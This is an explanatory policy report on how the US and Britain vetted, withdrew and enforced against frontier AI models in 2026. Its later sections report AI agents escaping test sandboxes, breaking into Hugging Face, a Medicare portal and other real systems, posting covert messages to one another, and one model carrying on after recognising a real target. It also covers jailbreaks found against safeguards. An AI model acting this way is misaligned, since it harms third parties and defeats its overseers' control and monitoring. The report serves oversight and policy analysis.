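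Legion dropped the suit after the models returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court never decided whether answering a prompt is an export. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said any company building on American AI still faced the threat of "arbitrary disruption" until policymakers set clear rules.

The government has not given up the power it claimed. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary procedure in Executive Order 14409. A short order followed by a settlement is hard to challenge, because the dispute may be over before a judge can rule. Other developers have to assume that the government could do the same to them.

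### What happened to products built on the model

GitHub had added Fable 5 to Copilot, its coding assistant, on the day the model launched. On June 12, GitHub (2026) announced that it had suspended the model throughout Copilot and apologised for the disruption. Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 remained available, so programmers could continue with a less capable model.

Some companies may not have known they were using Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to look for it in sales platforms, code-management tools and other software that calls Anthropic's API. A developer can request a model by its exact name or through an alias, a label that may point to the newest version. If the furniture shop's chat app used such an alias, it could have moved to Fable 5 on June 9 and lost it on June 12 without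 anyone at the shop choosing either change. Routing software, which picks a model for each request, can also change the model a company uses without anyone there choosing it.

If the developer had not set up a fallback (a second model that takes over when the first is unavailable), the shop's customers might stop getting replies in the chat window. If it had, they would get replies from a model on which the developer might never have tested its instructions. This matters little for a complaint about a chair, but Greenberg Traurig warns that a company may have promised its customers to handle data in a particular way, or may work in an industry where it has to validate a new model before using it.

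On July 16, two weeks after Fable 5 returned, a fault at GitHub's model provider caused up to 30.85% of Copilot's requests to the model to fail, according to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026). Users could avoid the problem by falling back to another model or the "Auto" setting. The fault lasted about four and a half hours, whereas the June shutdown lasted about 18 days and had no announced end. Fallbacks also worked in June, but only because the government had not restricted Anthropic's other models. If an order covered all of a provider's models, a developer would need a second provider.

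Customers of cloud resellers had to wait longer. On June 30 Anthropic said that Fable 5 would return the next day to its own platform, chat service and programming tools. It gave no date for Amazon's AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, promising only to restore access there "as quickly as possible". A hospital or bank whose security rules or contracts required it to buy software through one of these platforms could not switch to Anthropic's own API.

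The order created a different problem for companies with foreign staff. Under the deemed-export theory, an American company might break the law by letting a foreign employee use a tool that called Fable 5. The company would need to know its employees' nationalities and which of its tools called the model. Rozenshtein pointed out that a strict ban could exclude some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the fault. Lutnick's letter of June 26 removed the restriction on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees, two weeks after he imposed it.

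Britain's AISI also lost access while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web. It is one of the few public bodies able to check whether the safeguards worked. Security teams in the Glasswing programme lost time too. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said companies had only a short time to strengthen their defences before attackers made full use of such models, and the restriction shortened it. More than a hundred technology and security executives, including some from Google and Adobe, asked the government to reverse the order for similar reasons.

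These effects were fairly limited, largely because Fable 5 was so new. A company can add a model to its list of options in three days, but it can seldom rebuild a product around one that quickly, and most customers had been using an older Claude model the week before. The same order against Opus 4.8 would probably have done far more damage. A regulator with doubts about a model will therefore cause the least disruption by acting in the first few days after release, when it also has the least evidence from actual use.

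The damage to trust may last longer. Lawfare reports that Japan's Sakana AI advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and that the American defence contractor Palantir encouraged customers abroad to use open-weight models. Both companies have a commercial interest in making these appeals, and their statements don't show how many customers switched. But CEPA describes anger in Europe that the shutdown came with no warning or transition period, and foreign companies have good reason to hesitate before depending on a model that the American government can shut off in an evening. If they move to open-weight models, a later order won't reach them, even if the government has much better evidence than it had in June.

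## Voluntary testing in the United States and Britain

On June 26, 2026, two weeks after the Commerce Department forced Claude Fable 5 off the market, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies instead of the public because the US government had asked it to. No law required OpenAI to agree. Britain also relies on companies' consent, since its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release but has no legal right to see them.

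### A preview for about 20 companies

The White House's science and technology office and the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. OpenAI had already let the White House preview the model.

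Accounts differ on how much choice OpenAI had. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke to Sam Altman on June 24 and, according to Axios, wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Techopedia reports that Lutnick warned Altman against releasing it publicly without prior approval. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

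It is unclear who chose the customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. But Quartz (2026) reports that Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses and cyber defenders. But the restriction did far less damage than the withdrawal of Fable 5, because hardly anyone had built a product on GPT-5.6 yet and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. The software company behind the furniture shop's chat app would have waited two weeks for a better model without the shop's customers noticing.

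### What is known about the tests

Most of the published results come from OpenAI. Sol, the strongest of the three versions, did about as well as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a hacking test, while writing about a third as much text. In trials on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google's Chrome, Sol found flaws and produced pieces of exploits but did not complete a working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below "Critical", the highest risk level in its Preparedness Framework. The company also conceded that "benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way a model may be used", which would be equally true of a threshold set by the government.

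OpenAI layered several safeguards. It trained the model to refuse forbidden requests. Classifiers check each answer for help with hacking or biological weapons as the model writes it. If they detect a serious problem, the system can pause while a larger model reads the whole conversation and decides whether to withhold the answer. Flagged conversations can also lead to a review of the customer's account, which helps against people who keep rewording a request until one version works.

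OpenAI looked for universal jailbreaks by running automated attacks on these safeguards, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100 chips or their equivalent. Outside specialists also attacked the safeguards, and OpenAI continued testing during the preview.

Unlike Project Glasswing's members, the preview partners could test whether the filters interfered with legitimate work. But 20 vetted companies are a small sample of the people who write software, and they had little reason to attack the filters.

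Much less is known about the government's own tests. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, carried them out, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports these details but not the results or any standard the model had to meet, so outsiders can't judge whether the testers found anything or whether OpenAI changed the model because of the tests.

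On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". OpenAI widened the preview worldwide and put all three versions on general sale on July 9, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. OpenAI reported in the release documentation that, in long programming tasks, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. This matters to anyone who connects the model to other software, but under Executive Order 14409 only a model's hacking ability determines whether it needs review.

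### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework for voluntary reviews by the order's August 1 deadline but did not publish it. The official who confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the framework gives the government a 30-day preview of frontier models, and that the tests and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is not classified. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, report, citing three people familiar with the policy, that it focuses on the best models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and exempts models with open weights.

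The exemption for open models is understandable, because they were less capable than the best American models and Chinese developers would be unlikely to hand theirs to American officials. But review before release matters most for open weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI published that summer, could occasionally complete one of AISI's simulated attacks.

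OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework, and the White House went through it with staff from leading technology companies on August 4. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that these conversations mostly excluded smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the document. They argued that secrecy strengthened the biggest companies while everyone else had to work without knowing its contents. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators then asked how much the industry had influenced the framework.

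The framework was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what the public did not know about it, including which models it covers and who has access to it. The White House does not appear to have published the framework since.

Keeping the tests secret makes sense, but the same reasons don't apply to the procedure. The deadlines, the names of the responsible officials and the way a company can dispute a decision would be useful to a small developer preparing its first frontier model, but not to an attacker.

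### Releases after July

In August OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna with the same safeguards as before. According to OpenAI's documentation, the July versions remained in use in Codex, its programming tool, so two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol were available at once. It isn't publicly known whether the framework requires a new review for an update like this. The newer version of Mythos Preview did better in AISI's tests than the first, which suggests that some updates should be reviewed.

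Other companies also restricted their strongest models at first. In September Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations and said it was working with the government to add others. In October Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon first to trusted cyber defenders, though it is unclear whether officials had asked it to.

A senior administration official said in September that reviewing models before foreign partners see them "has been our policy with every new frontier model". If that is true, the reviews had become routine within three months of the request to OpenAI. The public still can't tell how long each review took.

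### The dispute over "de facto licensing"

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the United States now in effect licenses frontier models without a statute. It accepts that no single step created this system, but says officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. It also says the order against Anthropic served as a warning to other companies of what might happen if they refused. Conner, who also wrote this article, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

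The White House rejects this description. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official said that any tests or meetings with government experts were voluntary and that the June order rules out mandatory licences.

The White House is right that OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.6 in June without breaking any licensing law. But the official overstated the order's effect, because the order leaves in place the export powers Lutnick had used two weeks earlier. The administration says he used them after Anthropic refused a request, and OpenAI's lawyers would have been careless to ignore that.

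The arrangement is therefore best understood as a request backed by a credible threat. In some ways this is worse for companies than an ordinary licence, since a licensing law would normally include published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right to go to court. It is also looser, because a company can in principle release its model after 30 days whatever the testers find. Nobody knows what officials would do if a developer with a Mythos-level model declined to take part.

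The Center for American Progress is also worried about favouritism. A president could give one political party early access to a powerful model, or hold up a company while clearing a competitor in which his family had invested. These examples are hypothetical, but the government did not disclose how it chose the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 in June, so outsiders could not have detected favouritism in that decision.

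The think tank concedes that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

### The agency that sets the standard also applies it

The NSA's director helps set the classified standard for hacking ability and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. The people who set the standard would have to notice for themselves if the test was too easy to pass or the threshold was in the wrong place.

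The NSA also has its own use for a good hacking model, because part of its work is to break into foreign computer systems. It was already using Mythos Preview in April, and it might prefer that other people get such a model later. There is no evidence that this has influenced a decision, but an outside check would make the suspicion easier to dismiss.

The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors. Its candidates include MITRE, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have experts with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The government would make the final decision, as it does when it approves cloud services for federal use after an outside assessment.

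The order gives no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get a model early. The Federation's second proposal is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria based on what an organisation does, so that a water company, for example, could find out whether it qualifies.

Adding an assessor would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day review. The Federation considers this manageable because the centres already have the necessary contracts and secure buildings. A bigger weakness is that the centres would be more independent of AI companies than of the government. They already work closely with the agencies whose tests they would check, and the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would appoint them. They could probably catch technical errors, but they seem less likely to resist political pressure.

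### How Britain's institute tests models

Britain's government set up AISI in 2023. It runs capability tests, such as simulated attacks on company networks, to measure what a model can do, and safeguard tests to measure how well a model's filters work when specialists try to get past them.

A model's abilities in testing can differ greatly from what its safeguards let ordinary users do. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, but warned that this did not necessarily reflect what ordinary users could get from it. AISI then examined the safeguards. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, its specialists found a universal jailbreak that got the model to give forbidden answers to every malicious hacking question in the test, including in long tasks where it worked as an agent.

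That was a serious flaw, and finding such flaws is the best argument for letting outsiders test a model. A failure to find one is much weaker evidence about a model's safety. For example, AISI and other testers found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 before its launch, but within two days of the release Amazon's researchers reported a narrower way past the filters.

AISI can't require a company to provide a model, supply a particular version or wait for the results. If it finds a flaw, it can tell the company and, in some cases, the public, but it can't order the company to fix it. In the GPT-5.5 test, OpenAI supplied the malicious questions. This is convenient because the company knows what its filters are meant to stop, but testers who rely on its questions may miss dangers it has overlooked.

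### The American request to test first

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that the US should go first "because they're American companies".

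Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1, as AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged. AISI had already lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under Lutnick's June letter.

A government can reasonably want to repair its own systems before others learn how to attack them. But AISI is run by a close ally and had more public experience of testing such models than almost anyone. Making it wait could give a second group of specialists less time to find a fault before the public gets the model.

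The policy lasted only a few weeks. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it and that developers could again share models with AISI before release. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Two days later, Conner still considered it an open question whether the secret framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

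### Reynolds and mandatory testing

Some people in Britain want a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected the idea in a BBC interview on December 6, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). In the week before the interview, the prime minister and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had both warned about AI (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

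Reynolds argued that companies build the most advanced models in the United States first and, after a delay, in China. He said it would be "counterproductive" if a British law made the country lose access to these models (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). He also said the matter is "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (quoted in Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

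He is right that a British law would have a limited effect. It could keep a model off the British market, but it could not stop an American company from selling the model elsewhere, and a criminal abroad could still use it against a British hospital. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in September that testing is not enough and that countries have to strengthen their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*).

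Reynolds's fear of losing access is harder to assess. The EU has had binding rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, and the leading American companies still sell there. Britain is a much smaller market, so a company might be more willing to leave it, especially if the British test took a long time. But Britain has also lost access without such a law. The US government cut off Britain's testers in June and again in September, for reasons unrelated to British regulation.

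EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* reports that Reynolds prefers to rely on existing regulators for each sector. This works reasonably well for dangers that arise from a particular use. A medical regulator can examine a product that advises patients, whichever model it uses. But the ability to break into computers isn't specific to any sector, and a regulator that sees only finished products may learn that a model has this ability after attackers do. AISI partly fills this gap, as long as companies keep cooperating.

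### What voluntary access gives a government

The two countries' arrangements differ mainly in how much they reveal and in what happens if a company refuses.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests or decides | CAISI tested GPT-5.6; the NSA's director decides which models the order covers | AISI tests the models that companies provide |
| Time for testing | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Whatever the company agrees to |
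| What the public can read | The executive order, but not the framework or its thresholds | Some of AISI's methods and results |
| If a company refuses | No penalty under the order, but a risk of export controls | AISI has no power to insist |
| Who decides on release | Officially, the company | The company |

Voluntary testing can start quickly. AISI was testing models long before Britain had decided whether to have an AI law, and the US government arranged the GPT-5.6 tests before its own framework existed. A company that wants approval also has good reason to cooperate. OpenAI sent experts to Washington to explain GPT-5.6, but California's attorney general complained that the company was much less forthcoming with his investigators.

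The company, however, decides which models and versions to submit, and it can release a model while testers are still worried about it. It can also use a model internally for months without showing it to anyone outside the company.

The US government can put more pressure on companies than Britain can because it can threaten to use export controls. But this threat is a poor substitute for a legal right to test models. It does not clearly entitle officials to the weights, the unfiltered model or the provider's records, all of which the European Commission can demand. It also gives companies a reason to tell officials less, since damaging information about a model could get it banned.

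## Enforcement after harm has occurred

Privacy, consumer protection and computer crime laws apply to AI companies as they do to other companies. Unlike Britain's AISI, the authorities that enforce these laws can demand answers from a company, but they normally act only after something has gone wrong. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted ten days after a leak of ChatGPT users' data. In 2026, when AI models broke into real organisations' computers during tests, some of the victims heard about it months later.

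### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed payment details of about 1.2% of paying subscribers. On March 30, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante acted under Article 58 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets a national authority restrict or ban such processing, either temporarily or permanently.

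The Garante suspected several breaches. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, and it seemed to have no legal basis for training models on that data. ChatGPT made false statements about real people, although the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. OpenAI's terms excluded children under 13, but nothing stopped them from using ChatGPT. The Garante could move quickly because it could rely on a public leak, the company's terms and what anyone could see by using the product, without having to test the model.

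OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. On April 11 the Garante listed its conditions for lifting the ban. OpenAI restored the service on April 28, which was 29 days after the order. By then it had published a fuller privacy notice and given Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. Italian users had to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's permission. People could also ask OpenAI to delete false statements about them, though the company said it was technically unable to correct such statements. None of these changes required OpenAI to retrain the model.

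The block had little effect on other products. Microsoft's Bing, which used GPT-4, remained available in Italy, as did small products built on OpenAI's API. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while interest in tools for bypassing the block rose.

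In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times the company's Italian revenue in the period concerned. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The Garante's main achievement three years after its 2023 order was therefore what it had obtained in the first month. Italy could act alone in 2023 because OpenAI had no European headquarters then. The company has since opened one in Ireland, whose data protection authority now leads GDPR cases against it.

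Slower investigations can assess models that companies have already replaced. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada opened an inquiry into ChatGPT in April 2023 and published joint findings with provincial authorities in 2026. The regulators assessed only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the inquiry began, though they considered the findings relevant to later products.

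### The break-ins of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged that their models had broken into real organisations' systems. The dates for Meta's case are unclear, but the other cases took very different amounts of time to come to light.

| Company and target | Model | Break-in | Company found out | Target told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
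| OpenAI: Hugging Face | An internal research model, helped by GPT-5.6 Sol | From July 10 | July 19–20 | By July 21, but it had already noticed | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | An internal agent | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 23, by the Australian government |
| Anthropic: three organisations | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | From April | July 23–24 | July 27, though one was hard to reach | July 30 |
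| Google: three companies | Gemini, version not named | May | Late July | Date not given | September 18 |

OpenAI considers the Hugging Face intrusion the most serious case it has seen. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol that the company never meant to release. Sol, which has been on sale since July 9, reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private test data into a public dataset. The models were taking a hacking test without the safeguards that customers' versions have, and they broke out of the test environment to look for the answers. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials,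 on OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI's explanation changed as it learned more. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) called the research model "pre-release", and a week later it clarified that the model was never intended for the public. It did not report until August that, in late May, one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet. The people who dealt with a related outage on July 5 had not understood what those messages meant. A regulator relying on the first statement would have missed the most useful fact in the case, that OpenAI had about six weeks' warning.

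*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found six in which a model had broken into a real system. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic sells, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into that company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped after identifying the target as real. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

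In all three cases, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment, had left the connection open because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. That fairly describes how the incidents began, but in all four runs that hit the first organisation, Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real and carried on.

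Irregular was also involved in Meta's and Google's cases. Meta disclosed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another organisation, but did not name the model. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified it as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the victim's internal systems. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) adds that Meta had released the model in July. Axios says the test took place before deployment, so the break-in probably happened before the release.

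Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems because a fictional company in the test shared its name with a real one. The model stopped each time it found out, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Irregular says it told the AI companies involved in late July. Google contacted the victims but made no public statement until the Wall Street Journal asked in September. Willison (2026) quotes Google's explanation that the hacks did not warrant disclosure because the model had caused no harm and had ended each intrusion at once. That may be true, but nobody outside Google and the three companies could check.

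### The Medicare portal

OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency and then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. It read internal files and settings, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails released in parliament, OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12. It wrote to Services Australia on September 10, 83 days after the break-in, using an inbox meant for tips from the public. The government also lost time, as staff first saw the email the next afternoon and did not confirm the flaw until September 15. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

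OpenAI later apologised. It said it had waited to give a full account, but conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). Its agents had also entered the systems of the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had behaved in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The total includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the episodes had caused no known harm. No regulator could read that many transcripts, so officials depend on the companies to pick out the serious episodes.

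### Limiting, reducing or withdrawing a model

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes a way to deal with models that turn out to be dangerous after release, based on how companies respond to cyberattacks. The provider prepares a plan, monitors the model, makes a correction when it finds a problem, and afterwards repairs the fault and reviews what happened.

The corrections vary in severity. A provider can limit use by blocking particular customers, capping the number of requests or forbidding certain purposes. It can also remove functions, such as web browsing. The most severe correction is to withdraw the model for everyone. A provider with the milder options ready doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and a complete shutdown like that of Claude Fable 5. If it switched off web browsing, for example, the furniture shop's chat app would probably keep working.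 O'Brien and colleagues, who wrote about models behind an API and not published weights, also advised providers to establish in advance with developers that the provider may make such corrections.

This approach is hard to apply to the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI was the only user, so there was no customer to block. The company could still have limited its own use of the model. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. The agents that caused the trouble had also used unusually large amounts of computation for reasoning. Removing the unsolved tasks or capping the computation might have prevented much of the damage, although this is easier to see in hindsight.

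OpenAI did try to remove a function. After the outage in early July, it closed a known route to higher privileges, deleted exposed credentials, rebuilt the affected software service and restarted the tests. By July 8 the agents had reached the internet again by another route, and two days later they had working Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI had repaired the flaws it knew about without asking why the agents were looking for flaws. In terms of O'Brien and colleagues' plan, it returned to normal before finishing its analysis.

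After July 19 OpenAI went much further, deactivating and encrypting the research model and pausing some of its training. It kept GPT-5.6 Sol on sale, which was defensible. OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software can reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. Withdrawing Sol would have hurt developers without addressing the main cause, which was a different model running in a poorly monitored laboratory.

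OpenAI already used software to read its models' written reasoning in many training runs but did not apply it to these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

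The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a 1914 law that now prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in almost any business. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC can order a company to stop, and in some privacy cases it has made companies delete algorithms built on data they should not have had. It generally cannot impose a civil penalty for a first violation of this law, but it can seek one if the company later breaks an order.

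On September 30, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the FTC's inquiry into the two companies. On October 14, the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, as *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) first reported. The agency confirmed the subpoenas, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News). In demands of more than 50 pages each, the FTC requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to the summary in *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The FTC also planned to question executives and send demands to other AI organisations.

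*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply, "We will engage constructively with the FTC." Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. According to Axios, Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be costly and lead to changes in how it designs its models.

The request for marketing materials suggests how the FTC might build a case. If a company advertised its models as safe and well controlled while knowing they had escaped from tests, the FTC could call that deceptive without proving that a model had injured anyone. A case based on unfairness looks harder, because the known victims of the break-ins were mostly organisations and were not harmed as customers of the AI companies. An incident in which OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users fits consumer law better.

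A subpoena can also obtain facts that companies leave out of voluntary statements. On September 9, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI asking it to list every case in which its agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation, and to explain how it had overlooked nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents had posted on public websites over several weeks. A company faces no penalty for answering a senator's letter incompletely, but the FTC can ask a court to enforce its demands. The FTC may need that power, since California's attorney general has complained about OpenAI's answers to his subpoenas.

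### When the harm comes before release

Regulators can learn things from investigating real incidents that ordinary model tests do not reveal. The break-ins showed that several leading companhad relied on the same contractor and had not checked whether its test environment was sealed. They also showed that agents working on separate tasks could find ways to cooperate, which a test of one agent at a time would miss. One disclosure can also lead to the discovery of other incidents. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI's announcement and found intrusions going back to April.

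This benefit depends on companies disclosing incidents. OpenAI has said that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour during training and testing, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. California's reporting law did not cover the Hugging Face hack. Investigations can also discourage companies from looking for problems and disclosing them. Anthropic searched its records, published what it found and then received a subpoena, while a company that never searched would have had less to hand over. Regulators could reduce this problem by treating companies that disclose promptly more leniently and making late disclosure an offence in itself.

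The usual remedies also work poorly in such cases. Italy could pressure OpenAI by cutting it off from Italian users, but a company loses no sales when a regulator bans a model it never meant to sell. Deleting the model would prevent it from doing more harm but would not retrieve the data it had copied. A useful order would have to regulate how the company runs its laboratory, for instance by requiring sealed test environments, live monitoring and a deadline for warning victims. General consumer and privacy laws can sometimes apply to such practices when people's data is at risk, but they were not written for this purpose.

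Many of the break-ins happened during tests meant to find out whether a model was dangerous. A law that required more testing without setting containment rules could therefore lead to more such accidents. Government testers face the same risk. In early August, Britain's AISI and OpenAI both reported further escapes from tests (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*).

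Criminal law may not help much. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an Australian inquiry would consider whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI over the Medicare breach (Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). But liability under computer crime laws usually depends on what a person knew or intended, and OpenAI had asked its agent only to research medical spending. The Australian government plans to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

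## Proposals for licences and powers of withdrawal

Approval regulation would apply earlier than privacy and consumer laws, because a company could not sell a model, or in some versions train it, until a regulator had accepted evidence that it was safe. No government yet applies such a rule to everything a model can do. China makes companies wait for a review, but the review mainly covers their models' output. The European Commission can order a model off the market but doesn't delay ordinary releases. Researchers have been designing licences for frontier models since at least 2023, and in 2026 members of the US Congress introduced three bills that would give officials an explicit power to stop a model.

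### Three problems and a cautious case for licensing

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that frontier models need their own rules because of three problems. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed. Once a model is widely used, it is hard to stop people from doing harm with it. Its abilities can also spread quickly to people who get around the safeguards. By the end of summer 2026, there was an example of each problem. Mythos Preview had become good at hacking without being specifically trained for it, Amazon's researchers had got past Fable 5's filters, and Moonshot AI had published the weights of Kimi K3.

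The paper, which has 24 authors, including some who worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposes safety standards that companies would write with others and that could change quickly. Regulators would use registration, disclosure and protection for whistleblowers to learn what companies were doing. The options the paper considers for getting companies to comply are voluntary certification, an authority that can punish violations, and a licence for releasing a frontier model and perhaps for developing one.

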